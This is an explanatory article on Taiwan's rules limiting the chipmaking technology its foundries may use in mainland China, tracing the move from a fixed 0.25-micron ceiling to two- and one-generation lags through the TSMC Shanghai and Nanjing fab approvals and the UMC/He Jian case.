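# Taiwan's generation-lag rules for Taiwanese chip fabs in mainland China

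## How Taiwan limits what its chipmakers may build in mainland China

Since 2002, Taiwan has let its chipmakers build fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) in mainland China, but only with government approval and older technology than they use at home. The Ministry of Economic Affairs writes the rules, decides on each application, and caps the number of fabs Taiwanese companies may build there.

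The companies most affected are TSMC and UMC. Both are foundries, meaning that they make chips to other companies' designs.

### Wafers, nodes and the value of a lead

A fab makes many copies of a chip on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts them apart. The wafers relevant here are eight inches (200 mm) or 12 inches (300 mm) in diameter. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area but costs less than 2.25 times as much to process, so each chip is cheaper. Foundries also prefer the larger size for their newer processes. TrendForce's *300mm Wafer Fab Construction Picks up Steam Worldwide* (2024) gives this preference as one reason for the current wave of 12-inch fab construction. A government can therefore hold back a fab's competitiveness by restricting its wafer size as well as its technology.

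Chipmaking technology advances in steps called nodes, or process generations. Each is named with a length, such as 0.25 micron or 16 nanometers (a micron is 1,000 nanometers), and a smaller number means a newer node. The length once described a feature on the chip but is now only a label. "One generation behind" therefore means one node earlier in the sequence, not a fixed number of nanometers or years.

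Each new node lets a designer fit more circuitry into the same area or run it on less power. The first foundry to mass-produce a node can charge more because it has few rivals for the customers who need it. Once competitors reach the same node, price matters more. A rule that keeps a mainland fab one node behind therefore keeps it out of the early, more profitable market.

The limits hurt some companies' business. In August 2015, officials visited nine Taiwanese-owned businesses on the mainland. The Investment Commission's report on the trip, *政府機關（構）人員從事兩岸交流活動（參加會議）報告* (2015), records a complaint from the Shanghai subsidiary of ASE, which packages and tests chips. The subsidiary's annual revenue had fallen from about $40 million in 2008 to about $20 million. ASE blamed customers who had moved their orders, engineers who had left, and Taiwan's refusal to let it make high-end products on the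 mainland.

The military argument for the limits is that advanced chips have military uses. Liao (2024), in *美中對抗下我國先進晶片製造產業的管制政策與法律分析*, a law thesis on Taiwan's chip controls, lists codebreaking, hypersonic weapons and the newest nuclear weapons among them. US officials raised similar concerns in 2003. According to *調查報告（公布版）*, a 2025 investigation report by the Control Yuan, the oversight branch of Taiwan's government, US defense official Richard Lawless told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and others at a meeting in San Jose that year that companies building plants in China had to consider Taiwan's security. Also in 2003, two US officials warned Taiwan's National Security Council that China could use Taiwanese technology in missiles.

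### From "no haste, be patient" to "active opening"

The rules grew out of a relaxation of earlier policy. On September 14, 1996, President Lee Teng-hui urged business leaders at a meeting to go slowly on the mainland, under the slogan "no haste, be patient". Companies objected immediately, and a public debate followed over how far national security should override their interests.

In 2001 the government replaced that slogan with "active opening, effective management". It applied the new policy to chips on March 29, 2002, by announcing a plan to let fabs go to the mainland. *全球化下的高科技半導體產業移轉* (Yi 2004), a study by a foreign ministry officer, explains that Taiwanese companies needed to be near Chinese customers to win their orders, and that officials hoped a Taiwanese presence would also bring some discipline to the market there. Yi reports that people in Taiwan were still arguing in 2004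 over whether to open at all, and on what terms.

Taiwan came to apply "effective management" to fabs through the generation-lag rule. A complete ban would have left the Chinese market to others, while unrestricted investment would have let a company move its best process to the mainland whenever that was profitable.

### The legal layers

The limits are based on the act of parliament that governs dealings between Taiwan and the mainland, often called the Cross-Strait Act. Article 35 requires any Taiwanese person or company to get the economics ministry's permission before investing or entering into technical cooperation on the mainland. It also requires the ministry to sort products and lines of business into a prohibited class and a general class, according to national security and industrial development considerations, and to publish principles for reviewing individual cases. The article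 doesn't mention nodes or generations. Parliament left those to the ministry, so the ministry has been able to change the permitted technology without a new act.

The permit regulations rank below the act. They govern conditions and procedure and need the cabinet's approval. The ministry's list of prohibited products comes next. On September 4, 2015, the ministry amended this list so that Taiwanese companies could set up new mainland businesses to make wafers of 12 inches or less. These investments were subject to a quota, and each project had to satisfy the review principles and procedures, according to *Additional Items Open for Investments in Mainland China*, a note by the law firm Lee and Li.

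Those principles are in the lowest layer, a set of guidelines whose 2015 title translates roughly as the Operating Guidelines for Reviewing and Supervising Key Technologies in Mainland Investments in Wafer Foundries, Integrated Circuit Design, Packaging and Testing, and Liquid Crystal Display Panel Plants. The ministry amended the guidelines on the same day as the list and set the quota at three 12-inch fabs.

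The generation lag belongs to this lowest layer, and its popular description differs from the law. Officials and journalists speak of "N-1" or "N-2", where N is the newest node in production in Taiwan. Neither the law firm's note nor the Investment Commission's account of the 2015 amendment uses either term. TechSpot, a technology news site, gave the usual press version when it wrote that Taiwanese chipmakers may produce abroad only what is "at least one generation behind" their production at home. That wording covers every foreign country, but the guidelines, as their name indicates, apply only to the mainland. A separate 2025 law on overseas investment, which TechSpot also described as an "N-1" rule, extends beyond the mainland.

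### How an application proceeds

The Taiwanese investor files the application, not the mainland subsidiary that will run the fab. Article 35 lets a company declare a small investment after making it, up to an amount the ministry sets. In 2015, companies asked the visiting officials to allow after-the-fact filing more widely, arguing that they could miss business opportunities while waiting for permits.

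Fabs have had a heavier approval procedure from the start. TIPLO's *Wafer Fab Investing in Mainland China Must Reserve Controlling Power* (2002), a law firm's summary of the ministry's July 2002 draft, describes an examining group and a supervising group with members from several agencies and the economics minister as convener. TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002) explains that under the final guidelines of August 9, 2002, an examining group first approved the investment, and the company then needed an export permit from a group of experts before it could go ahead. The government could therefore still stop an approved project just before the technology left Taiwan.

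The ministry's Department of Investment Review, formerly the Investment Commission, handles this work and brings large cases before a formal meeting. It also handles investment in other countries. The Central News Agency's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026) reported that the department's meeting approved another $20 billion for TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona on July 2, 2026.

UMC's purchase of its Chinese partners' shares in its Xiamen fab shows some of what reviewers weigh. Liu (劉韋廷), who covered the commission's decision for the financial news site Anue, reported that UMC was to pay 4.858 billion yuan, about $783 million, over three years. The commission noted that the fab ran 28-nanometer and 40/55-nanometer processes, that it had become profitable, and that mainland ownership would fall to zero, which would give UMC every seat on the board. It saw no harm to Taiwan's industry and approved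 the deal. It also asked UMC to guard its trade secrets, keep the technology out of China's arms industry, and carry out a plan to invest NT$130 billion in Taiwan over the next three years. Through the last request, which did not concern Xiamen itself, the commission was using a mainland approval to hold the company to its spending at home.

The political climate can also affect approval, even if the rules stay the same, because a project that meets every technical condition still needs the ministry's consent. DIGITIMES's *兩岸情勢添變數 台廠投資布局轉趨審慎* (2026) predicted in July that applicants would face stricter review because a new Chinese law on "ethnic unity", which claims jurisdiction over people and companies outside China, had angered senior officials in Taipei.

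The guidelines cover supervision after approval as well as review, and ministry officials get some of their information from visits. On the 2015 trip they learned that TSMC's Shanghai subsidiary ran 70% of its production on 0.18- and 0.15-micron processes, although the commission had by then allowed it to go as far as 0.13 micron. At Hejian, UMC's eight-inch fab in Suzhou, they found 0.13-micron production and two full lines producing 60,000 wafers a month. But this was a research trip rather than an inspection. An economic institute conducted the interviews, and the companies supplied the figures.

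Article 86 of the act sets the penalties. A company that invests without permission faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$25 million, and the ministry can order it to stop. If the investment is of a prohibited kind and the company continues despite the order, or stops and later resumes, the people responsible risk up to two years in prison. The largest single fine is roughly a thousandth of what UMC agreed to pay for the Xiamen shares, so fines alone would hardly deter a foundry. The risk of prison and the need for the same ministry's consent to the next project are probably stronger deterrents.

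Article 35 gives the ministry the power to permit investment and requires it to consult "relevant agencies" on the product list and the review principles. The article does not mention the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet agency responsible for policy toward mainland China, which press accounts sometimes confuse with the ministry. The council can shape fab policy and advise on it, but the ministry issues the permits. Article 33 does name the council and gives it a part in deciding which posts in mainland organizations Taiwanese people may hold.

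### Three ways to set the limit

Suppose a company has developed four nodes, A, B, C and D, and D is the newest it produces in Taiwan. The government could limit the company's mainland fab in three ways. A fixed ceiling sets the most advanced node allowed, here A. An N-2 rule keeps the fab at least two generations behind the newest node, so it allows nodes up to B. An N-1 rule keeps it at least one generation behind, so it allows nodes up to C. If the company later starts producing a fifth node, E, in Taiwan, the fixed ceiling stays at A, while the N-2 limit moves up to C and the N-1 limit to D.

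| Limit | Allowed while D is the newest | Allowed once E is in production |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling at A | A | A |
| N-2 | A and B | A, B and C |
| N-1 | A, B and C | A, B, C and D |

The fixed ceiling is the easiest to enforce, since an official needs to know only what the mainland fab is making. It also becomes stricter over time unless the ministry raises it. When E arrives, the gap between the best node in Taiwan and the best node allowed on the mainland grows from three generations to four, and the mainland fab becomes more outdated. Under N-2 and N-1, the gap stays constant, so the permitted technology advances with the company's progress in Taiwan. This rewards the company for continuing to invest at home. It also allows the mainland fab to eventually use any node, provided that something newer has replaced it in Taiwan.

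In 2002, Taiwan barred its chipmakers from using processes more advanced than 0.25 micron in mainland China. It replaced that ceiling with a required lag of two generations in 2010 and shortened the lag to one generation in 2015.

The table leaves two questions open because it covers only one company and omits construction time. The first is whose best node the lag is measured from. Suppose a second Taiwanese foundry's best node is C. If officials measure from each company's own best node, N-1 limits this foundry to B in mainland China. If they measure from the best node anywhere in Taiwan, which is D, the foundry may build C there, and the rule does not restrain it at all. The difference matters in practice for UMC, which trails TSMC. The press phrase about chips made "at home" fits either reading, and the accounts of the 2015 amendment by Lee and Li and the Investment Commission do not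 settle which is correct.

The rules also do not specify the date of the comparison. A company might apply while D is its newest node and open the fab after E has entered production. The limit would be C if measured at application or approval, but D if measured at the start of production. In the Shanghai case, the commission approved a particular process and later relaxed the limit to 0.13 micron by a further decision. If it treats newer fabs the same way, a company could ask to use D once E arrives, but a fab with an existing permit would not be upgraded automatically. The Shanghai case is weak evidence for this, however, because that fab began under a fixed ceiling.

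### What the rules do not reach

These rules restrict Taiwanese companies that invest in fabs much more than those that help others build them. On October 3, 2023, Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build plants in Shenzhen suspected of belonging to a chip supply network for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions. Wang Mei-hua, then economics minister, promised to look into the companies' dealings. The Control Yuan opened its own investigation and published a report in March 2025.

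The report takes both the allegations and the companies' replies from the press. L&K Engineering, which had worked for two of the plants, PXW and Pensun, said its mainland subsidiary did only interior fitting, wiring and pipework, and handled no restricted materials or production equipment. Topco Scientific said its job at PXW was wastewater treatment and that it had won the contract in early 2022, before the United States blacklisted PXW. United Integrated Services said it had never signed a contract with Huawei, though a subsidiary had renovated interiors at a third plant, SwaySure. Cica-Huntek acknowledged installing chemical supply systems for PXW and Pensun from June 2022 but denied providing any equipment for making chips.

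None of these replies denies the work. The companies' defense is that the work was not chip technology, and in the terms of the generation-lag rule they have a point. A fab cannot run without clean rooms, chemical lines and water treatment, yet a drainpipe has no node, and a rule that counts generations has nothing to count. The act's default also runs in the companies' favor. Under Article 35 investment needs permission, whereas ordinary business with mainland customers is lawful unless the ministry has put that kind of business on a list. (One of the four has since had an unexpected connection with the rules: Topco's chairman at the time, J.W. Kuo, became economics minister in May 2024.)

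The Control Yuan has not said publicly whether it thought any of the four had broken the law. It withheld the second of its three findings, which it sent to the economics ministry with a request for improvements. In a finding it did publish, it complained that Taiwan's protection of sensitive technology is scattered across separate laws and orders on national security, trade secrets, investment and exports. An expert it consulted identified a more specific gap in the export rules, which cover technology tied to goods but not technology on its own or important data. Two attempts at a single law on sensitive technology had already failed after industry objected that the drafts were too broad. The Control Yuan also observed that some companies invest on the mainland without applying.

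Other laws also protect some chip technology. In December 2023 the government published a list of 22 key technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that anyone who steals such technology and leaks it to China faces up to 12 years in prison. That law targets theft, so it would not apply to a contractor selling its own services.

Taiwan's limits on where its companies make chips do not control where they sell the finished chips. In June 2026, after allegations that the server maker Supermicro had diverted Nvidia's AI chips to China, the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that work on amending the law had begun, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026). Two weeks later, the legislator Chung Chia-pin objected that Taiwan's controls on exports to China covered only 12 categories of goods, and asked for advanced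 chips and chipmaking equipment to be added. SETN's *半導體設備輸中管制不足？* (2026) reported that Kung agreed to review the list.

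## TSMC's Shanghai fab and the fixed technology ceiling

On March 29, 2002, Premier Yu Shyi-kun ended Taiwan's ban on chipmaking investments in mainland China. Taiwanese companies could apply to build eight-inch fabs there, up to a total of three by 2005. An applicant first had to build a 12-inch fab in Taiwan and bring it to volume production, according to IT World Canada's *Taiwan eases restrictions on China chip investments*. The government gave priority to projects that would use second-hand equipment and postponed a decision on new equipment for two years.

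A chipmaker that moved to 12-inch wafers would have spare 8-inch machines. Under this plan, it could ship them to mainland China and keep its cheaper, more advanced production in Taiwan.

### The conditions of August 2002

According to TIPLO, the economics ministry's guidelines of August 9, 2002 contained six conditions. Only a wafer manufacturer based in Taiwan could apply. It had to have a 12-inch fab there in "basic mass production", meaning that customers had approved the process and the fab had shipped goods to fill their orders. It had to keep control of the mainland company and, in principle, invest in it directly. The mainland fab could use only 0.25-micron or older processes. Applicants that contributed machines from an existing fab had priority. The mainland company had to give the applicant any intellectual property it obtained that should belong to the applicant.

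Permit holders also had to report regularly on their finances, technology, use of capacity, marketing, research and payroll. If a company withheld information or gave false figures, the ministry could cancel the permit in serious cases. It could also reject the company's later applications, or ask other agencies to cut off its research subsidies, training support and loans.

### TSMC's two approvals

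TSMC was the first to apply. In September 2002 it asked to invest $898 million in a new subsidiary that would build an eight-inch fab in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai, according to DVHardware. Yi dates the first-stage approval to the end of February 2003, a month later than DVHardware does.

To pass the first stage, a company's 12-inch fab in Taiwan had to reach basic mass production. To pass the second, the same fab had to reach an economic scale of production, and reviewers also considered costs, market conditions and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). The ministry made the second test a condition of TSMC's first approval and later wrote both tests into guidelines for companies that wanted to follow TSMC. TSMC could not move chipmaking equipment into the Shanghai building until it passed the second stage, so it had a strong reason to expand its 12-inch production in Taiwan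 quickly.

The Investment Commission gave the second approval on May 10, 2004. The approval allowed TSMC to invest $371 million over three years and to ship eight-inch equipment for processes no finer than 0.25 micron, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC approved for Shanghai investment*. Production began at the end of October 2004, about 25 months after TSMC applied.

By then Taiwanese foundries could mass-produce chips at 90 nanometers, or 0.09 micron. The Shanghai fab opened at 0.25 micron, four generations behind (0.18, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.09), or three if 0.15 is counted as a variant of 0.18. The N-2 rule that later replaced the fixed ceiling would have let TSMC open with 0.15 micron, two generations ahead of 0.25.

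### UMC and He Jian

UMC became involved in a mainland fab without applying for permission. He Jian Technology (also spelled Hejian) was registered in Suzhou in November 2001, four months before Taiwan's government allowed any such investment. Its chairman and many of its engineers came from UMC.

Prosecutors later charged UMC's chairman and vice chairman over the arrangement. The two men complained about the prosecution to the Control Yuan (監察院), whose 2011 report reproduces the indictment and the main rulings. The report masks the defendants' names, but Shen's *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial* identifies them as Robert Tsao and John Hsuan.

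According to the indictment, Tsao and Hsuan wanted to contain SMIC, a foundry founded in Shanghai in 2000. In August 2001 they agreed on a plan with Frank Yu, an American investor who controlled nearly $100 million. Yu's group would set up a fab, He Jian, and UMC would supply it with old equipment, staff and orders. More than 100 UMC employees moved to He Jian, attracted by offers of 1.23 times their old salary plus shares. Prosecutors also alleged that UMC built a computer link, which staff called the "internet café", that let He Jian's engineers download UMC's confidential production data.

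In January 2002, UMC's board agreed to sell a broker $255 million of equipment for 0.25-micron and older processes. Prosecutors said the machines were meant for He Jian. Newspapers reported the sale on April 1, and UMC canceled it two days later, citing a recovery in the chip market.

TSMC's main Taiwanese rival was helping He Jian, which, according to the indictment, began small-scale production in June 2003 and had a 0.18-micron process by September. TSMC followed the procedure, and its Shanghai fab opened more than a year later and could use nothing finer than 0.25 micron.

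The authorities pursued the matter in four separate proceedings:

| Proceeding | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NT$2 million fine on He Jian's chairman for investing without permission | February 2004 | The cabinet revoked it in October 2008 |
| NT$3 million fine on Tsao for failing to disclose the arrangement | April 2005 | The courts overturned it, finally in November 2009 |
| Criminal charges against Tsao, Hsuan and a third executive | January 2006 | The courts acquitted all three; the case ended in October 2010 |
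| NT$5 million fine on UMC for investing without permission | February 2006 | Still before the Supreme Administrative Court in 2011 |

A district court acquitted the defendants in the criminal case in October 2007, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in December 2008. A year later, the Supreme Court set aside the acquittals of Tsao and Hsuan. It wanted to know why a He Jian employee had reported to them on construction, and why UMC had included He Jian staff in its own round of promotions. The High Court acquitted the two men again at the retrial in September 2010. It found no flow of money between He Jian and their accounts or UMC's, and no proof that they had directed He Jian's fundraising. Prosecutors did not pursue the case further.

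Shen's report describes the charge as illegal investment, but the official record shows that it was breach of trust and false accounting. The acquittals therefore did not settle whether UMC had broken the investment rules, which was the issue in the NT$5 million fine. The ministry argued that UMC had taken part in founding He Jian by helping with construction, equipment, production problems, accounts and plans for a stock listing. In return, He Jian had agreed to give UMC a 15% stake with a book value of about $110 million. UMC said it would appeal against the fine, which the Taipei Times (2006) converted to $154,564, about a seven-hundredth of the value of the stake.

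### The 0.18-micron decision

TSMC applied to use 0.18-micron technology in Shanghai in early 2005, according to SSTI, and waited nearly two years for an answer. During that time, the main argument based on export controls weakened. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of mostly Western states coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses, lets each member decide on its own exports. In 2004, Yi already saw its members becoming more lenient toward China. By late 2006, as the trade journalist James Montgomery reported, the arrangement permitted Taiwanese chipmakers to use 0.18-micron processes abroad, so Taiwan's own ceiling had become stricter than the arrangement's.

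The remaining obstacle was domestic politics. President Chen Shui-bian's Democratic Progressive Party was divided over mainland investment, and the Taiwan Solidarity Union, a smaller pro-independence party, opposed further opening. In early 2006 the government had reversed its 2001 slogan to "active management, effective opening". On December 14 it announced stricter reviews for large mainland investments and for all chip projects. Applicants would appear before a panel led by the economics minister.

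Four days later the ministry announced that it had approved two fabs. *Cross-Strait Investment* (2006), a cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, concluded that the tougher procedure had given the government political cover. The economics minister, Steve Chen, told US diplomats that opponents had received some "consolation", without saying what it was. On the same day, the ruling party's chairman, Yu Shyi-kun, complained that the government was making it too easy for technology companies to go to China. Yu had announced the opening himself as premier in 2002. The diplomats attributed his complaint largely to his rivalry with the premier at the time for the presidential nomination.

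As late as December 21, a newspaper quoted the vice economics minister as saying that the 0.18-micron decision would not come before the end of the year, because agencies needed more time to consult. The government approved TSMC's application on December 29. TSMC (2006) welcomed the decision, predicted more orders from Chinese customers, and promised to keep building 12-inch fabs in Taiwan. The company had already started moving suitable equipment to Shanghai in anticipation of approval.

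The change did little to narrow the gap. At 0.18 micron, the Shanghai fab was three generations behind 90 nanometers, but TSMC was by then moving to 65 nanometers, which put the fab four generations behind again.

### Powerchip and ProMOS

The two fabs approved on December 18 belonged to Powerchip and ProMOS, which made DRAM memory chips. Both companies had applied in December 2004 and had gone two years without a formal reply. They had since refiled to ask for 0.18-micron technology, but the ministry allowed them only 0.25 micron.

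In return, Powerchip promised to invest about $14 billion in Taiwan over four to five years, and ProMOS promised to build a 12-inch fab on the site of its eight-inch plant there, according to Taiwan Today's *MOEA panel reviews, approves PRC-bound IT investment bids* (2006). The minister argued that employment would rise because the new 12-inch fabs would need more workers than the dismantled eight-inch lines.

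These projects and TSMC's filled the quota of three, though a year after the date the government had set in 2002. ProMOS chose Chongqing, where it planned to make power-management and display chips for phones instead of DRAM. The city government reportedly agreed to put up $200 million, and ProMOS was still building the fab at the end of 2007. Powerchip had chosen Suzhou but was still at the planning stage. In April 2008, TSMC's was the only Taiwanese-owned fab operating on the mainland, according to *Challenges to Foreign Investment in High-Tech Semiconductor Production in China* (Yinug 2009), an article by a US International Trade Commission trade analyst.

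Rupert Hammond-Chambers, president of the US-Taiwan Business Council, had expected some delay. He told Montgomery in 2006 that the two companies' 0.18-micron lines in Taiwan were busy, so it would make sense to hold the permits until demand fell and then move the machines.

### Guidelines past their date

The US-Taiwan Business Council, an association that promotes business between the two, complained more broadly that the guidelines had expired in 2005 and the government had not replaced them. In *Time for Taiwan to Act on Comprehensive Cross-Strait Technology Investment Guidelines* (2010), it argued that Taiwan had "squandered several years" in which its companies could have gained on Chinese and South Korean competitors. Yinug also wrote that the rules had technically expired, but took this from an earlier Council report.

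The ministry continued to enforce the 0.25-micron ceiling after 2005, and its minister still referred to "current regulations" in December 2006. Probably only the timetable announced in 2002, which covered three fabs up to 2005, had expired. Applicants could not tell when the ministry would decide or how many more fabs it would allow. The government permitted investment in chip packaging and testing in April 2006 but had not issued any licenses seven months later, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council (2006).

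The Council wanted Taiwan to adopt export controls modeled on US ones. Experts cited by Yinug said the United States generally allowed chip technology to go to China once it was at least three generations old. Such a rule would have let TSMC open in Shanghai with 0.18 micron in 2004. The Council's members stood to gain from looser rules, but its complaint about delay was fair, since TSMC, Powerchip and ProMOS had each waited about two years.

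### The Shanghai fab after 2006

In September 2010, TSMC got permission to use 0.13-micron technology at its Shanghai fab (LaPedus, 2010, *TSMC gets nod for 130-nm production in China*). Taiwan replaced the fixed ceiling with a two-generation lag the same year. Officials said they had decided the case on its own merits. TSMC would pay for the upgrade out of its earnings in China, and officials thought its technology was less likely to leak because it owned the whole fab (De Maesschalck, 2010, *TSMC gets approval to use 130mm tech at Chinese fab*).

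The most advanced chipmakers had reached 45 nanometers by 2008, so 0.13 micron was at least three generations behind. By 2015, the limit may no longer have mattered much to TSMC. Most of the fab's production that year still used older processes, which suggests that the fab had customers for them and little need for anything newer.

### The dispute over opening

Yi's study describes the debate among Taiwanese politicians, officials and companies in these years. Opponents feared that a mainland fab would draw suppliers and engineers there, break up Taiwan's cluster of chip companies, and put people out of work. They also worried about how much capital was going to the mainland, which by May 2004 accounted for an estimated 71.6% of Taiwan's investment abroad. Taiwan was investing about 2% of its GDP there each year, compared with roughly 0.05% for the United States and Japan. Opponents argued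 that Beijing could use that dependence to put political pressure on Taiwan, and that better chips would strengthen the Chinese army that threatened it.

Supporters answered that customers wanted chips made near their Chinese factories and would otherwise order from someone else. They also argued that Taiwanese companies could raise the money abroad, leaving more capital at home for other uses, and that China could buy the technology from other countries. TSMC and UMC had been pressing since 2001 to enter China before mainland competitors could grow.

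SMIC offers a test of both positions because Taiwan's rules did not bind it. It turned a profit in the last quarter of 2003, listed its shares in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004, and was moving to 90 nanometers later that year. Analysts put it three to four quarters behind TSMC at that node. So when TSMC opened in Shanghai at 0.25 micron, SMIC was already four generations ahead in the same city. This badly weakens the military argument for the ceiling, because a Chinese weapons program that needed finer chips than TSMC could make in Songjiang had a domestic supplier.

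The ceiling may still have protected something that a node number does not measure, such as skill at running a fab with few defects. In early 2007, the head of Taiwan's chip industry association told US diplomats that SMIC was good at building factories, but that this only took money. A UMC vice president said that SMIC had fallen further behind, especially at 90 nanometers. But both spoke for SMIC's competitors, and by mid-2008 SMIC was producing at 65 nanometers, one generation behind the most advanced level, so its early progress had slowed somewhat but not stalled.

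The supporters' forecast of lost business did not come true in these years either. Taiwanese foundries had 72.9% of the world market in 2001 and about 70% in 2006, according to Yi and the American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Semiconductor Industry* (2007). SMIC did win orders from customers of TSMC and UMC, including Qualcomm and Broadcom, and its low prices hurt UMC more than TSMC. But few of the foreign rivals that supporters had warned about built fabs in China. In 2008 only two foreign-owned fabs were operating there, TSMC's and a joint venture between South Korea's Hynix and Europe's STMicroelectronics. Yinug blames this on weak intellectual property protection as well as foreign governments' restrictions, so many companies might have stayed away from China even without any rules.

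The fears about jobs and capital are harder to judge because Taiwan allowed so little investment in mainland fabs. The Shanghai fab had sales of $160 million in 2006, when TSMC made a profit of $3.8 billion and Taiwan's chip industry grew by about 23%, largely through investment at home. One eight-inch fab with old machines could not have done the damage that opponents predicted, and it is little evidence of what would have happened if Taiwan had let its companies build freely.

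## TSMC's Nanjing fab and the move from two generations behind to one

Ma Ying-jeou, who became president of Taiwan in 2008, wanted closer ties with Beijing, and technology companies pressed his government to loosen the rules on mainland investment. They pointed to South Korean and Japanese competitors that were expanding there, according to AFP's *Taiwan lets chip firms invest in China* (2010). On February 10, 2010, the economics ministry met part of their request by letting Taiwanese foundries take stakes in Chinese foundries or acquire them, as Chuang and Shen reported in *Taiwan government allows wafer foundries to take shares of rival companies*. Until then, Taiwanese foundries could build their own eight-inch fabs on the mainland, within the quota of three, but could not buy into Chinese foundries.

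### Two generations behind

The generation lag entered the chip rules as a condition on Taiwanese companies buying into Chinese ones. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Taiwan to end ban on LCD, chip investment in China*, an official named Huang said the Chinese company's production technology had to be at least two generations behind what the Taiwanese investor used at home. This condition is narrower than the shorthand "N-2" suggests, because it applied to these deals and measured the lag from the investor's own technology, not from the best in Taiwan. This is Huang's wording as the press reported it, and the guidelines may have put it differently.

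On the same day that Taiwan set the two-generation rule for chips, it gave LCD panel makers easier terms. They could build up to three advanced plants on the mainland if these stayed one generation behind Taiwan, according to domain-b's *Taiwan liberalises LCD, chip investments in China* (2010).

The ministry saw no urgency to lift its ban on new 12-inch fabs and kept it in place. Huang said that the government also had no plans to loosen the limits on building wafer plants. A TSMC spokesperson told AFP that the company would upgrade its existing mainland plant to cope with "fierce competition", as IndustryWeek's *Taiwan Hi-tech Firms Rush to Exploit Relaxed China Rules* reported. In September, TSMC received permission to use its 0.13 micron process in Shanghai. Its newest process in volume production was then 40 nanometers, so a lag of two generations would have allowed 90 nanometers, which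 is one generation more advanced than 0.13 micron.

The amendment also allowed TSMC to own part of SMIC. In November 2009 the two companies had settled a lawsuit over TSMC's trade secrets and patents, and the settlement included SMIC shares. By late March 2010 TSMC had reportedly asked the government for permission to take a 10% stake (Clarke, 2010, *TSMC applies to take 10% stake in SMIC*). The government agreed, and TSMC received its first shares in July.

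That approval seems inconsistent with Huang's condition. SMIC had been making 65-nanometer chips since 2008, which put it one generation behind TSMC's 40 nanometers, not two. In practice, the condition was looser than the press had reported. Perhaps the ministry applied it only where a Taiwanese investor would control the Chinese company or supply its technology, or it may have made an exception for a small stake that TSMC had won in a lawsuit.

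### One generation behind

By 2015 Taiwanese companies could also invest in 12-inch fabs on the mainland, but only through a merger, an acquisition or a joint venture, according to Lauly Li's *MOEA eases China investment rule*. UMC was building a 12-inch fab in Xiamen with the city government and a Fujian state company. Powerchip had agreed with an investment company owned by the city of Hefei to make driver chips for LCD televisions.

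TSMC did not want a partner and had asked the cabinet and the ministry several times to change the rules. The amendment of September 4, 2015, allowed Taiwanese companies to wholly own up to three 12-inch fabs on the mainland. In Li's account of the proposal, the technology had to be one generation less advanced than "the company's most advanced technology". If the final guidelines kept that wording, officials compare each company's mainland process with its own best one, so UMC cannot use TSMC's progress to justify a more advanced process in Xiamen.

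As further conditions, the ministry would ask applicants to invest in research on more advanced technology in Taiwan and would require them to buy materials there. The research condition reinforces the incentive that the lag already gives companies to keep investing at home. The materials condition addresses the older fear that suppliers would follow the fabs to the mainland.

Shen Jong-chin, the vice economics minister, defended the change mainly as a response to competition. Intel and Samsung already had 12-inch plants on the mainland. Beijing planned to raise 120 billion yuan ($18.75 billion) for its chip industry, and the ministry forecast that China would have 31% of the world market by 2018. Chu Ping, a spokeswoman for the Investment Commission, conceded that Taiwan was "already a bit late", according to AFP's *Taiwan relaxes law on tech production in China* (2015).

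Shen also warned that Taiwan's chipmakers could fail to win a share of the Chinese market, as its panel makers had. But panel makers had operated under a one-generation lag since 2010, so their failure is no evidence that the same lag would save the chip industry. A better argument for the change was that the old rule had obliged any company that wanted a 12-inch fab to share it with Chinese partners, usually local governments, which brought those partners closer to the technology that Taiwan was trying to protect. TSMC's spokesperson said that a wholly owned subsidiary would protect its trade secrets better.

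The opposition, led by the Democratic Progressive Party, had repeatedly warned that easing the controls would tie Taiwan's economy more closely to the mainland's. A generation lag does not limit those ties, because a fab one generation behind needs about as much capital and as many engineers as a newer one, and its owner has just as much to lose if Beijing applies pressure. The quota addressed this objection more directly by limiting the number of such fabs.

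### TSMC's application for Nanjing

On December 7, 2015, three months after the amendment, TSMC applied to build a wholly owned 12-inch fab in Nanjing, along with a center to help Chinese customers design chips for its processes. TSMC (2015) planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month and expected to start volume production at 16 nanometers in the second half of 2018. The project would cost about $3 billion and employ 1,700 people, according to *TSMC applies to build factory in China* (Lisa Wang, 2015).

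The fab was large for the mainland but made up only about 2.5% of TSMC's planned capacity. The Chinese market provided just 6% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2015, down from 8% in the second. TSMC was investing for growth, since its sales there had risen by an average of 50% a year for five years.

The Investment Commission first sent the application to a technology review team set up by the ministry's Industrial Development Bureau, and other agencies then considered it. AFP's *Taiwan approves TSMC plans for $3 bn plant in China* (2016) reported that the commission approved the fab on February 3, 2016. The process took 58 days, compared with about 20 months for both approvals of TSMC's Shanghai fab. The approval also came at a politically convenient time, after the Democratic Progressive Party had won the presidency in January but before it took office in May.

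On the day TSMC applied, its newest process in volume production was 16 nanometers. The Nanjing plan therefore met the one-generation test on only one of the three dates officials could have used.

| Event | TSMC's newest node in volume production in Taiwan | How far behind 16 nanometers was |
|---|---|---|
| Application, December 2015 | 16 nanometers | Not behind |
| Approval, February 2016 | 16 nanometers | Not behind |
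| First production, 2018 | 10 nanometers, then 7 nanometers the same year | One generation, then two |

TSMC based its argument on the last of these dates. Wang reported that the company told the government it would have been making 10-nanometer chips in Taiwan for more than a year by 2018, which would put Nanjing one generation behind. The commission evidently accepted this, because it would have had to refuse under either of the other dates. So in this case, at least, officials compared the mainland fab's technology at the planned start of production with what TSMC expected to be making in Taiwan by then.

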